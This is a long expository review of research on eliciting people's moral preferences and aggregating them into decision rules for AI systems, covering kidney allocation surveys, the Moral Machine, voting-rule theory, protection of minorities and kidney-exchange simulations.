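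Boerstler and colleagues were surprised that models of different people agreed 73 to 75% of the time, almost as often as models of the same person on different days. However, the models of different people used all of each person's sessions, while the single-day models used one session each and so contained more error. This extra error probably made people look less consistent from day to day than they are.

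### Sacrificial dilemmas a week apart

A similar pattern appears in moral choices that don't involve kidney patients. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked 288 people, nearly all of them British, about six dilemmas in which one person would die so that five could live. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether someone should carry out the sacrifice, and did so again six to eight days later.

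About half of the ratings (49%) changed. Many of these changes were small, but 14% crossed the midpoint, meaning the person switched between thinking the sacrifice should and should not happen. That figure ranged from 8% to 20% depending on the dilemma, and 46% of participants never crossed the midpoint. Boerstler and colleagues deliberately chose difficult pairs, and the averages and spread they report suggest that two answers from the same person would differ somewhat more often, roughly one time in five.

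Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that answers to artificial dilemmas were about as stable as answers to two questionnaires about morality, which suggests that people don't change their answers just because the dilemmas are artificial.

### How people reach their answers

A survey records which patient someone chose but not why. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about kidney allocation. The interviews included two of the hard pairs from Boerstler and colleagues' second study.

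Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or otherwise did not weigh an attribute in proportion to its size. For example, some cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. One of them thought the suffering would be enormous whether one child or two lost a parent. Others ignored time on the waiting list until it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average.

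People also took shortcuts. Many ignored an attribute if the two patients differed only slightly on it. When the choice was still hard, some chose based on the attribute they cared about most, while others gave each patient points for every advantage and compared the totals. Sometimes one attribute changed how much another mattered. For example, two participants counted child dependents only if the patient or the children were young.

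Four participants changed their minds while explaining themselves. One had said that a patient's ability to work should not matter, then found that it affected their decision because they saw it as a sign of quality of life. Six were unsure of their judgements, and some said they might judge differently if they had more information about the patients.

Thirteen of the 20 people interviewed thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys. Some hoped it would be impartial where they were not, and one wanted a computer to do "the cold math" to avoid feeling guilty. But 17 wanted caution and substantial human oversight, and several said a person should make the final decision. Twenty interviews can show that some people reason in these ways, but not how common each way is. People may also be wrong about how they decide.

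### What a weighted sum misses

Most preference models in this field multiply each of a patient's attributes by a weight, add up the results, and predict that the person will choose the patient with the higher score. In such a model, a third dependent adds exactly as much to a patient's score as the first.

Suppose a respondent treats having any dependents as equivalent to four extra years of life and ignores the number. Consider two comparisons:

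| | First patient | Second patient | Respondent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison 1 | 1 dependent, gains 10 years | No dependents, gains 12 years | First patient |
| Comparison 2 | 3 dependents, gains 10 years | 1 dependent, gains 12 years | Second patient |

The model can predict the first choice only if its weight for each dependent is worth more than two years of life, and the second only if that weight is worth less than one year. No single weight meets both conditions, so the model will get at least one comparison wrong however many answers it is trained on. A researcher might attribute the error to noise, even though this respondent gives the same answer to each comparison every time.

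*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) proposes a two-stage model. It first learns a rule for each attribute of a patient, then combines the results to predict a choice. A rule might ignore the attribute, apply a threshold, or give each extra unit less weight, and it can depend on the patient's other attributes. On kidney decisions, the model was at least as accurate as earlier models. Even where it is no more accurate, it has the advantage that participants can read the rules and say whether they recognise them as their own.

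### When people would rather flip a coin

Some people waver because they do not want to choose. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked two groups 15 questions about which patient should get a kidney. The 60 people in one group had to choose a patient. The 62 in the other could choose to flip a coin instead, and did so in about 30% of their answers.

Many of the people who flipped a coin seem to have leaned towards one patient but not considered that a good enough reason to decide who gets a kidney. Researchers often assume instead that people are undecided only when the options seem about equally good, in which case those who flipped a coin would split evenly if forced to choose. In the group that had to choose, the more popular patient in each question received 83% of the votes. In the group that could flip a coin, the more popular patient would receive 77%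 if the coin flips were divided evenly and 89% if they were left out. The 83% is about what we would expect if 70% of the people who flipped a coin would have chosen the more popular patient when forced to choose.

The difference can matter a great deal to a patient. McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who are identical except that one has three alcoholic drinks a week and the other has four. Participants overwhelmingly favour the lighter drinker when they have to choose, but most flip a coin when they can. A program trained on the forced answers would turn down the second patient every time because of one drink a week. (People choose the coin far more often than language models do, according to *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025).)

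To represent indecision, McElfresh and colleagues give a score to each possible response (choosing A, choosing B or flipping a coin). The probability of a response is *e* raised to the power of its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all three responses. In their simplest model, the score for choosing A is the value of A minus the value of B, and the score for choosing B is the reverse. The coin's score is fixed for each person but differs between people. Suppose it is 1. If A's value is 0.5 higher than B's, the model predicts that the person will flip a coin 55% of the time and choose A 33% of the time. If A's value is 2 higher, those figures are 27% and 72%.

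Their other models represent different reasons for not choosing. In a second study, the researchers fitted all of them to 106 people who had flipped the coin at least once in 40 comparisons:

| When the model predicts a coin flip | People it fitted best |
|---|---|
| The patients are close in value | 29 |
| The patients are far apart in value | 11 |
| Both patients have a low value | 8 |
| Both patients have a high value | 22 |
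| Neither patient is clearly better on every attribute | 0 |

A neural network fitted another 30 people best, and simpler models without a special account of indecision fitted the remaining six. The researchers fitted each person's model to only 20 answers, so the diagnosis for any one person is not very reliable. Still, closeness clearly does not explain everyone's indecision.

Indecision also makes stability harder to measure. Someone who regards two patients as equal may pick one on Monday and the other on Thursday without changing their view. Boerstler and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that the patients themselves are not indifferent to the choice. If a respondent really regards the patients as equal, a program could represent that view with a lottery.

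### Choosing the next question

People tire of answering questions, so some researchers use active learning, in which a program chooses each comparison based on earlier answers. The program avoids questions whose answers it can already predict and tends to ask about close calls, where people waver most.

In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) compared two forms of active learning with asking questions at random. They used simulated respondents, whose true preferences they knew. Active learning worked well when a respondent's weights stayed constant and only the final choice was noisy. One version, which tracks uncertainty about the weights, did better than random questions even when the noise was heavy. It also recovered quickly if the weights changed early and there were only five attributes.

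The program's questions did no better than random ones, and sometimes worse, when there were ten attributes and the respondent's weights changed after 20 or 30 questions. By then the program was choosing questions based on outdated answers. Its questions also had little or no advantage when the weights fluctuated from one question to the next, or when the respondent's way of deciding differed greatly from the model's.

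It is unclear from Boerstler and colleagues' sessions whether participants changed their weights or merely answered close calls inconsistently. Active learning is much safer in the second case. It is also risky for people who use the thresholds and shortcuts described in the interviews, because a program that assumes a weighted sum will choose its questions badly for them. Researchers could reduce these risks by giving less weight to early answers and mixing in some random questions.

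### Whether the wavering cancels out

Such lapses mostly don't matter for population totals in a large survey, because one person's lapse in one direction cancels another's in the opposite direction. Suppose that 60% of people lean towards patient A, and that everyone goes against their own leaning 14% of the time. The survey will record 57% for A (0.60 × 0.86 + 0.40 × 0.14), which is still a majority, but a smaller one than the true figure. So wavering of this kind could not have reversed the Moral Machine's main results, although it may have made people's settled preferences look weaker.

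The reply assumes that both sides waver equally. Suppose instead that 45% of people lean towards A and choose A 95% of the time, while 55% lean towards B but choose B only 75% of the time. The survey will record 56.5% for A, although most people lean towards B. Some would call this the right result because they think firm views should count for more than weak ones. But if the survey asks each person only once, nobody can tell from the results that this has happened. Averaging also doesn't remove any bias that most people share.

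Averaging over many people does not help when a program models one person, for example to advise a doctor according to the doctor's own values. Other people's answers cannot cancel out this doctor's lapses, so researchers would have to ask the doctor the same questions several times. If the doctor leans towards A and chooses it 80% of the time, a single answer will be misleading 20% of the time, but the majority of five answers will be misleading only about 6% of the time. This calculation assumes that the answers are independent, which is a reason to spread them over several days. Repeating the questions does not help if the doctor is evenly split.

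Boerstler and colleagues conclude that surveys should not guide policy on matters as grave as kidney allocation unless they test whether answers change over time. That seems right for models of individuals and for closely divided questions, but stricter than necessary when a large majority agrees.

### Changing one's mind

People sometimes change their answers because they have thought again or heard a good argument, and a machine that follows their values should presumably follow the new view.

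Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested whether people had reasons for changing their answers by asking participants about the same dilemmas a third time, and 241 gave usable answers. A change of mind based on reasons should usually last. But people who had crossed the midpoint of the scale between the first and second rounds were more likely than others to cross it again between the second and third, returning to the side where they had started. About 16% of participants reported changing their minds after thinking about a dilemma or discussing it, but they accounted for only about 17% of the changed ratings between the first two rounds, so their ratings changed hardly more than anyone else's. The researchers acknowledge that people are poor judges of why they change their minds, but the evidence suggests that most of the changes were wavering.

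The interviews are more likely to show reflection, because the interviewers kept asking for reasons. The four participants who changed their minds did so as they thought of considerations they had missed. Keswani and colleagues suggest adding short discussions to surveys to encourage this kind of reflection.

There is also some evidence of lasting change. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reports that, over time, the models that best fitted several participants shifted significantly and simple AI models became worse at predicting people's answers. Wavering alone would make predictions poor from the start, but it should not make them steadily worse.

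If a person is wavering, a programmer should average all of their answers, but if the person has changed their mind, the older answers should count for less. A lasting change does not always come from reflection, though. A participant who considers only life expectancy by the tenth session may have concluded that nothing else matters, or may just be tired of reading about the other attributes.

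## How many people's answers become one decision rule

Because a driverless car has no time to poll the public before a crash, Noothigattu and colleagues did nearly all of the work in advance. They took 18,254,285 comparisons that 1,303,778 people had made on the Moral Machine website, about 14 each, and reduced them to 23 weights. In a dilemma, the car would use these weights to score each option and carry out the highest-scoring one. The researchers intended this only for dilemmas that the car had no technical way to avoid and that the law did not settle.

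The system has four steps:

1. Collect: voters compare pairs of options.
2. Learn: a program fits a preference model to each voter's answers.
3. Summarise: the program combines all the voters' models into one.
4. Aggregate: when a dilemma arises, the program applies a voting rule to the preferences that the summary model predicts.

The method combines the voters twice because the summary model describes an imaginary population whose members rank the options differently, rather than one average person with fixed opinions. The last step is a vote among those members.

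### Fitting a formula to one voter

The researchers used the Thurstone-Mosteller model, which dates back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone's work in 1927. In this model, each option has a utility, a number for how good it seems to the voter at that moment. The average utility is a weighted sum β·x, where x lists the option's attributes and β lists the voter's weights. Each time the voter chooses, each option's utility varies independently around its average, following a bell curve with a variance of 1/2, and the voter picks the option with the higher utility.

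The difference between two such utilities has a variance of 1, so the probability that the voter chooses option x over option z is Φ(β·(x − z)), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The probability is 50% when β·(x − z) is 0, 84% when it is 1 and 98% when it is 2.

Suppose a voter's weights are 0.5 for each adult spared, 0.8 for each child spared, and −0.4 if the group spared was crossing illegally. Sparing two adults who are crossing legally has an average utility of 2 × 0.5 = 1.0. Sparing one child who is crossing illegally has an average utility of 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. The difference is 0.6, and Φ(0.6) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that this voter will spare the adults 73% of the time. If the child were crossing legally, the difference would be 0.2 and the probability of sparing the adults would be 58%.

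In practice nobody knows the weights, and the program has to work them out from the answers. It searches for the weights that make those answers most probable. Suppose the voter faced both of these dilemmas, and spared the adults when the child was jaywalking but the child when the child was crossing legally. With the weights above, the probability of this pair of answers is 0.73 × 0.42, or about 0.31. If the weight for a child were 1.2, it would be 0.58 × 0.58, or about 0.34, so the larger weight fits better. With more answers, the program maximises the log-likelihood:

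log L(β) = Σ log Φ(β·(xⱼ − zⱼ))

Here xⱼ is the option the voter chose in comparison j, and zⱼ is the option the voter rejected. The function is concave, so a program can search for its maximum by moving uphill without getting stuck at a lower peak. This makes it practical to fit a separate model for each of more than a million voters.

The model allows for wavering and predicts that it will happen mostly on close calls, where the kidney respondents also wavered. But because the model is a weighted sum, it cannot represent the thresholds and shortcuts that people described in interviews.

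### From a million formulas to one

Ideally, the summary model would give the same results as a vote among all 1.3 million individual models. Noothigattu and colleagues saw no straightforward way to calculate the weights that would come closest to this. Instead, they looked for the weights that bring each option's utility as close as possible to the average of the utilities in the voters' own models. They measured closeness with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. They proved that the best weights by this measure are the averages of the voters' weights. If half of the voters give a child a weight of 0.8 and the other half 0.4, the summary model uses 0.6.

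Averaging weights can give a different result from a majority vote. Suppose 60% of voters favour option A by a utility difference of 1, and the other 40% favour B by a difference of 2. The average difference is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, so averaging selects B. In a vote, 84% of the first group and 2% of the second would choose A, so A would win with about 51%.

B's supporters may simply be more consistent than A's, rather than feel more strongly. The model assumes that every voter's utilities vary by the same amount, so it can fit a very consistent voter only with large weights. If two people care equally about sparing children, the one who answers more consistently will have more influence on the average.

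### Why the choice of voting rule stops mattering

The summary model still needs a voting rule, and there are many to choose from. Plurality counts first places. The Borda count gives an option one point for every option that a voter ranks below it. Copeland's rule counts how many other options it beats in head-to-head votes. These rules can disagree about the same ballots, as an example in Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022), *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, shows. It amounts to 11 voters with these rankings:

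| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | A | C |
| 3 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | A | B |

A beats both B and C by six votes to five, so A wins under Copeland's rule. But B has five first places to A's four, and 14 Borda points to A's 12, so B wins under plurality and the Borda count.

Noothigattu and colleagues proved that this kind of conflict cannot happen in their summary model. The option with the highest average utility wins or ties for first under every voting rule that treats all voters alike and is monotonic and neutral. A rule is monotonic if moving an option up in some voters' rankings never worsens its result. A rule is neutral if it treats all options alike, so that swapping two options on every ballot swaps their results. Most familiar rules meet these conditions, including the three above.

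The proof relies on a relation called swap dominance. Option A swap-dominates option B if, for every ranking that puts A above B, at least as many voters hold that ranking as hold the same ranking with A and B exchanged. In the Thurstone-Mosteller model, an option with a higher average utility always swap-dominates one with a lower average, because the bell curves differ only in where they are centred.

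Suppose that A swap-dominates B, but some monotonic and neutral rule picks B and not A. For each pair of rankings that differ only by exchanging A and B, we can swap the two voter counts by exchanging A and B on just enough ballots. This only moves B up and A down, so by monotonicity B still wins and A still loses. But the new ballots are the old ones with the two names exchanged, so by neutrality A must now win, which is a contradiction. Any monotonic and neutral rule that picks B must therefore also pick A.

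The system is also consistent when options drop out, which many voting systems are not. Suppose half of the voters rank five options in the order X, U, V, Y, W and the other half in the order Y, W, X, U, V. X wins the Borda count. If U and V become unavailable, Y wins, although nobody changed their mind about X and Y. This cannot happen when the Borda count or Copeland's rule is applied to the summary model, because both rules then always choose the option with the highest average utility.

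These advantages are real, but they come almost entirely from the modelling assumptions. Before the program holds its vote, it replaces the voters with a population scattered around a single average opinion. Such a population has no factions. The 11 voters in the table could not come from it, because some put A first and B second and others put B first and A last, but none put A first and B last. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem would not apply if they summarised the voters with several models instead of one.

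The bell curve itself matters less. Fioravanti and colleagues obtained similar results for a range of other standard distributions and for many more voting rules. They found that without such a model, it is unclear even what "the best option" means, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

When voters have different utilities, the winner of a vote can be much worse on average than the best option. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) bounds this loss for the Borda count using a number k, which is larger when people more reliably vote for the option they value more. The best option's average utility is at most k(1 + e⁻ᵏ)/(1 − e⁻ᵏ) times the winner's, which is about 2.2 times for k = 1 and 5.1 times for k = 5. For large k, the worst case is close to this limit. Reliable voters can produce worse results because, if they always pick the option they value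 more, their votes look the same whether they value it slightly more or much more.

With only two options, as in every Moral Machine dilemma, all of these voting rules amount to a majority vote and the theorem adds almost nothing. The important choice in that case is to average the weights.

### What the agreement figures measure

To see how much the averaging changed, Noothigattu and colleagues tested the summary model on 3,000 dilemmas. For each one, they repeatedly drew a voter at random and generated a ranking from that voter's model, then used the Borda count to find the winner across the rankings. The summary model picked the same winner 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. Averaging therefore rarely overrules a majority of the modelled voters in this data.

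The test compares one model with other models, so it cannot measure how well any of them describes real people. The Moral Machine data has 23 attributes and only about 14 answers per voter, so many different sets of weights fit the same person's answers. The researchers could measure this kind of error only in simulations, where they knew the true weights. With 20 attributes, a vote using the fitted weights gave the right winner 74.6% of the time when each simulated voter gave 30 answers, and 88.2% of the time when each gave 100. The researchers expect much of the noise in people's answers to cancel out across a million voters.

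A decision can agree with the modelled voters and still be morally wrong, because the summary model copies any prejudice that most of them share.

### Learning about one voter from the others

Researchers can compensate for having so few answers per person by assuming that members of a group tend to have similar values. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) treats each person's weights as a random draw from a distribution for the whole group, such as a country. This hierarchical model simultaneously estimates the group's average weights, how much its members differ, and each member's own weights.

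It also learns which weights tend to go together. If people who give a high weight to infants usually give a high weight to pregnant women, an answer about infants helps to predict the same person's choice about a pregnant woman. To reduce the number of weights, Kim and colleagues replaced the Moral Machine's characters with 18 broader attributes, such as being female, old or a doctor. (They also used a logistic curve in place of Φ, as in the Bradley-Terry model that the kidney researchers fitted.)

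The test of the hierarchical model used samples of between four and 128 people who had each completed a full session of 13 dilemmas. The model learned from each person's first eight answers and predicted the other five. Its predictions improved steadily as the sample grew. A model that fitted each person separately did not improve, because it did not use other people's answers. The hierarchical model also outperformed models that gave everyone the same weights, which is evidence that the individual differences it found were real.

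However, the model makes unusual people look more typical than they are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group's average weight for sparing the young is 1 and that its members' weights vary around this with a variance of 1. One member's estimated weight, based only on their eight answers, is −1, a preference for sparing the old. With so few answers, this estimate has an error variance of 3. The model averages the group's figure and the member's, counting each in inverse proportion to its variance, which gives (1 × 1 + ⅓ × −1) / (1 + ⅓) = 0.5. By this estimate, the person probably favours the young. If ten times as many answers also gave −1, the error variance would fall to 0.3 and the combined estimate to −0.54.

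This conclusion is sensible if the odd answers were careless, but mistaken if the person belongs to a real minority. The mistake does little harm if the next step is to average everyone's weights, because pulling individuals towards the average hardly changes the average itself. It is more serious if the next step is a method that tries to give minorities a share of the decisions, because some of their members will no longer be identifiable in the data.

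### What averaging does to a minority

Even if a program knew everyone's weights exactly, averaging them would give minorities less than their share of influence. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, show this with a simple population in which the majority all have one set of weights and the minority all have another, with both sets scaled to the same overall size. They measure the minority's influence by how often it gets its way when the two groups disagree.

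Suppose there are two attributes. A 70% majority of the population cares only about the first, so its weights are (1, 0). The other 30%, the minority, cares only about the second, so its weights are (0, 1). The average weights are 0.7 × (1, 0) + 0.3 × (0, 1) = (0.7, 0.3).

The groups disagree whenever one option is better on the first attribute and the other is better on the second. The averaged weights favour the minority's option only if its advantage on the second attribute is more than 7/3 times its disadvantage on the first. If we draw each dispute as an arrow from the majority's option to the minority's, on a graph with one axis for each attribute, all the arrows lie within a right angle, and the minority wins the disputes whose arrows are within arctan(3/7) = 23.2° of the second axis. If disputes are equally common in every direction within that right angle, the minority wins 23.2/90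 of them, or about 26%, although it makes up 30% of the population.

The shortfall grows as the groups' values move further apart. The angle between the two sets of weights measures how far apart they are: at 0° the groups rank everything alike, and at 180° they rank everything in opposite orders. The formula that Feffer and colleagues derive gives these results for a 30% minority:

| Angle between the groups' weights | Disputes the minority wins |
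|---|---|
| 30° | 29.6% |
| 60° | 28.3% |
| 90° | 25.8% |
| 120° | 21.1% |
| 150° | 12.5% |
| 180° | 0% |

A minority that broadly agrees with the majority wins nearly its full share of the disputes between them, while one that completely disagrees wins none. Its weights cancel part of the majority's, and what remains still favors the majority.

These figures depend on giving every voter's weights the same overall size, which Noothigattu and colleagues did not do. If the minority in the first example answered more consistently and had weights of (0, 2), the average would be (0.7, 0.6), and the minority would win 45% of disputes. Averaging therefore does not always give a minority less than its proportional share of wins, but its influence then depends on how consistently its members answer as well as on its size.

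### When people answer strategically

People who know that a program will average their answers may be able to get a better result by misreporting their values. Feffer and colleagues treat this as a game in which each group chooses what weights to report. They look for a pure-strategy equilibrium, a pair of reports that neither group could improve on by changing its own. ("Pure" means that the groups do not choose their reports at random.)

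The majority always wins in such an equilibrium, because whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that makes the average rank options exactly as the majority truly does. In the example, the minority reports its true weights, (0, 1). The majority reports roughly (0.90, −0.43), pretending that the second attribute counts against an option. The average is then 0.7 × (0.90, −0.43) + 0.3 × (0, 1), or about (0.63, 0), which gives the majority's true ranking. The minority now wins no disputes, and no other report would help it.

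When the groups are close in size and almost completely opposed, there is no pure-strategy equilibrium, so whatever the two groups report, at least one can do better by changing its report. For a 30% minority, this happens when the angle between the groups' weights is about 155° or more.

Feffer and colleagues argue informally that individuals would arrive at the same reports without coordinating if they knew the groups' sizes and the direction of the average. Visitors to the Moral Machine did not have this information and had almost no influence over the outcome. Strategic answers are a more realistic worry when a few dozen people with a stake in the outcome design an algorithm together.

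### Medians and random choice

A median is harder to manipulate than an average because exaggerating an extreme answer does not move it. One version takes the median of each weight separately. Feffer and colleagues report that no individual can gain by lying under this rule, although a group acting together sometimes can. In their example, however, more than half of the population gives the weights (1, 0), so the median is (1, 0) and the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Another version, the geometric median, is the point with the smallest total distance to everyone's weights. It is also (1, 0) in this example, and individuals can sometimes gain by lying under it.

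Under random dictatorship, the program picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences, so a minority with 30% of the population decides 30% of the time on average. Nobody has a reason to lie, because an answer matters only if the program picks the person who gave it.

The obvious objection to picking one person at random is that it leaves grave decisions to chance and ignores everyone else. The effect also depends on how often the program draws. If it draws once and installs the result in every car, the minority has a 30% chance of deciding every case and otherwise decides none. If it draws again for each dilemma, each group decides close to its share of cases over time, but two identical accidents can have opposite outcomes, and no one could give the victims' families a reason for the difference.

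### Averaging the angles

Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) prove in *The End Justifies the Mean* that a single fixed set of weights can treat minorities proportionately, which had been unclear for some years. Their rule, the angular mean, chooses the weights that minimise the average squared angle to the voters' weights. In the two-group example, the groups are 90° apart and the angular mean lies 27° from the majority's weights, compared with 23.2° for the ordinary average. With the angular mean, the minority therefore wins 27/90 of disputes, exactly its 30% share.

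With more than two groups, the guarantee is weaker than it sounds because it counts comparisons that nobody disputes. A group that makes up 30% of the population will agree with the decision rule on at least 30% of comparisons, assuming that comparisons are equally common in every direction. But two groups whose weights are 90° apart agree on half of all comparisons, so a 30% minority could lose every dispute and still agree with the rule more often than the guarantee requires. For a minority of that size, the guarantee prevents the majority from deciding every dispute only if the two groups' weights are more than 126° apart.

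The angular mean can also produce a strange compromise when two groups are completely opposed. Suppose that 70% of people care only about sparing the young, 30% care only about sparing the old, and neither group cares about a second attribute. The angular mean lies 54° from the majority's weights, which gives a weight of about 0.59 to youth and either 0.81 or −0.81 to the second attribute. The minority gets its share of the decisions, but only because the program gives the most weight to an attribute that neither group cares about. This makes the decisions arbitrary, which would be more obvious if they were made by lottery.

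Baharav and colleagues compared the angular mean with four other rules on weights from the Moral Machine, a kidney survey and a food charity. On the original data, the choice of rule made almost no difference. For the Moral Machine, the voter who agreed least with the result agreed with it on about 81% of comparisons under every rule. Feffer and colleagues' objection therefore matters little in practice when people's weights are as similar as those in the Moral Machine data. Among the 404 kidney respondents, however, the person who agreed least with the result agreed with it on only about 33% of comparisons, whichever rule was used.

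The rules gave very different results when the researchers kept only the two attributes that divided people most. On the kidney data, the respondent with the least agreement now agreed with the ordinary average on less than 0.1% of comparisons, and with the angular mean on about 0.8%. The angular mean's result still satisfies the guarantee, which entitles one person out of 404 to only about 0.25%. A more flexible rule, Proportional Sequential Borda, raised the figure to about 19%. It ranks options one at a time, and after each choice it reduces the influence of the voters who contributed most to that choice. However, no single list of weights describes its decisions, which makes it harder for the public to inspect.

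### Sharing out a series of decisions

Another possibility is to keep the voters' models separate and make sure that each group wins some of the time. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, study voting rules that do this over a series of decisions. Under a simple majority vote, a group that always votes together can win every decision if it has 51% of the voters. Under the rules they recommend, such a group should win about 30% of the decisions if it has 30% of the voters.

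One of these rules, the Method of Equal Shares, gives every voter the same budget. Suppose 100 voters each have one token and face ten decisions, so each decision costs ten tokens. Only voters who approve of an outcome pay for it. A minority of 30 can therefore afford three decisions, and a majority of 70 can afford seven.

Another rule, Proportional Approval Voting, gives one point for a voter's first success, half a point for the second, a third of a point for the third, and so on, then chooses the series of outcomes with the most points. It also divides ten disputed decisions seven to three between the same two groups. A third rule, Sequential Phragmén, spreads the burden of each decision over the people who support it, to keep anyone's burden from growing too large.

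The rules require different amounts of information about the future. Proportional Approval Voting offers the strongest protection, but it requires a full list of the decisions in advance. The Method of Equal Shares requires only the number of decisions. Sequential Phragmén requires neither, so it is the only one of the three that could work for accidents, but its guarantee is weaker. It ensures that enough decisions please at least one member of a group, though this may not be the same person each time.

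Chandak and colleagues tried the approach on the Moral Machine data. They fitted a model to each of 197 countries, rather than to each person, because 13 answers per person were too few for an accurate individual model. They then had the countries' models vote on new dilemmas and compared the results with those of a single model trained on equal numbers of answers from every country. Where the countries did not already largely agree, voting spread satisfaction much more evenly among them. But treating each country as one voter hides minority views within it and gives a small country as much influence as a large one.

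Making results more equal doesn't have to make people much less satisfied on average. In data from American elections, where voters decide many contests on one ballot, Proportional Approval Voting produced more equal results than choosing the most popular option in each contest, and average satisfaction was almost as high.

The harder problem is that these rules make a decision depend on earlier ones. If the majority got its way in the last two accidents, the car in the third may kill a different person than it would have if the same accident had happened a week earlier. People can accept taking turns when the same groups share a long series of modest benefits. A group that loses today can then expect to win later, but a person killed by a car can't benefit from their group's later wins.

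## From survey to allocation: kidney exchange and food donation

Kidney exchanges and food charities make decisions slowly enough for people to check the results, and researchers have carried out the whole procedure, from survey to allocation, in both settings. Freedman and colleagues used answers from the public to allocate kidneys. A second team asked the people who run, supply and depend on a Pittsburgh food charity where its donations should go.

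### How a kidney exchange finds its swaps

A matching program treats the exchange as a graph. Each point is a patient-donor pair, and an arrow runs from one pair to another if the first pair's donor could give a kidney to the second pair's patient. A swap is a loop of arrows. In the earlier example with three pairs, the two possible loops share a pair, and an ordinary program breaks the tie between them arbitrarily, depending on how its solver works.

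Surgeons perform all the transplants in a loop at the same time, because a donor might back out once their own patient had a kidney. Exchanges therefore limit loops to two, three or four pairs. If loops of three are allowed, finding the best combination is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large pool.

Most exchanges also give some transplants more weight than others. In the United States, a committee sets the weights based on factors such as whether the patient has previously donated an organ and which hospital registered the pair. Freedman and colleagues call this process opaque and ad hoc.

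### Choosing what may count

The 100 participants in the first survey named age most often. Eighty thought a kidney policy should consider it, and ten thought it should not. Health-related behaviour, such as diet and drug use, came next (53 for, 5 against), followed by health problems unrelated to the kidneys (44 to 9). Dependents came far behind (18 to 5), and the researchers kept only the first three factors.

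An open question like this measures what comes to people's minds as well as what they approve of. The instructions gave age as an example, which probably raised its count. Only nine people said that criminal record should matter, but the researchers concede that 30 might have agreed if asked directly. Dependents may also have dropped out as a factor because they didn't come to mind. People interviewed later about kidney patients gave them a good deal of thought.

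The researchers then reduced each category to two values, with skin cancer in remission representing poor general health. This produced eight profiles, and each participant in the second survey judged all 28 possible pairs, for a total of 8,092 choices.

### From choices to scores

The Bradley-Terry model turns such choices into scores. It treats each comparison as a contest, and gives profile *i* a score pᵢ such that the probability of choosing *i* over *j* is

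P(i > j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

Freedman and colleagues illustrate the model with three patients and 100 people judging each pair. Suppose 63 people choose *a* over *b*, 72 choose *a* over *c*, and 58 choose *b* over *c*. Only the ratios between scores matter, so we can fix the score of *a* at 1.00. The best-fitting scores are then 0.57 for *b* and 0.40 for *c*, which predict 64%, 71% and 59%. The fit is close but not exact because the model has only two free numbers to fit three percentages.

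The eight profiles came out as follows:

| Age | Drinks before diagnosis | Other health | How often chosen | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 a month | Healthy | 94.0% | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 a month | Cancer in remission | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| 30 | 5 a day | Healthy | 63.2% | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 a month | Healthy | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 a day | Cancer in remission | 43.5% | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 a month | Cancer in remission | 36.3% | 0.024 |
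| 70 | 5 a day | Healthy | 23.6% | 0.011 |
| 70 | 5 a day | Cancer in remission | 6.4% | 0.003 |

Heavy drinking counted against a patient more than a history of skin cancer did, at either age. Together, the two outweighed youth, since a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank ranked above a 30-year-old with both drawbacks.

The paper also reports scores from a second version of the model, which calculates each profile's score from its three attributes. As printed, these scores put the healthy heavy drinker of 30 above the light drinker with cancer, reversing the order in the table. This looks like a labelling mistake. In a model of this kind, the score for two drawbacks together should be the product of their separate scores. The printed scores for drinking and cancer are 0.291 and 0.132, whose product is 0.038, but the paper prints 0.038 beside the healthy 70-year-old instead of the 30-year-old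 with both drawbacks. Reassigning the same numbers so that the products are correct can give exactly the order in the table. The simulations used the first set of scores, so the mistake did not affect them.

### Why the scores only break ties

Suppose that 90% of people would give a kidney to patient A rather than patient B. The model then gives A nine times B's score, because 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9. This ratio measures how consistently people choose A, not how much more they think A's life is worth. If every participant chose A for a reason they considered slight, the ratio would still be enormous.

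A program that treated the scores as the value of a life and maximised the total would save one healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank and let seven other patients, one of each remaining profile, go without a kidney. The top profile's score of 1 is about twice the other seven scores combined (0.48). Letting the seven go without would be a terrible choice, and the survey doesn't support it, because respondents never weighed one patient against several.

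Freedman and colleagues prevent this by running the program twice. The first run ignores the profiles and finds Q, the largest number of patients who can get a kidney. The second run finds the highest total score among solutions that serve at least Q patients. In their example with four pairs, the program can arrange either a three-way swap or a two-way swap but not both. It must choose the three-way swap, whatever the patients' profiles.

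### What the scores did in simulation

The researchers ran the ordinary program and the adapted one 20 times each, and each run simulated five years of daily matching. Pairs joined and left the pool each day. Half of the proposed transplants fell through, as real ones often do because of late medical problems or a surgeon's refusal.

Both programs matched about 62% of pairs overall. The tie-breaking rule does not guarantee this, because it only preserves the number of transplants on a given day, and the choice of patients that day changes who is available later. The ordinary program matched every profile at about the same rate, while the adapted program matched the top profile nearly twice as often as the bottom one, a large effect for a rule that only breaks ties.

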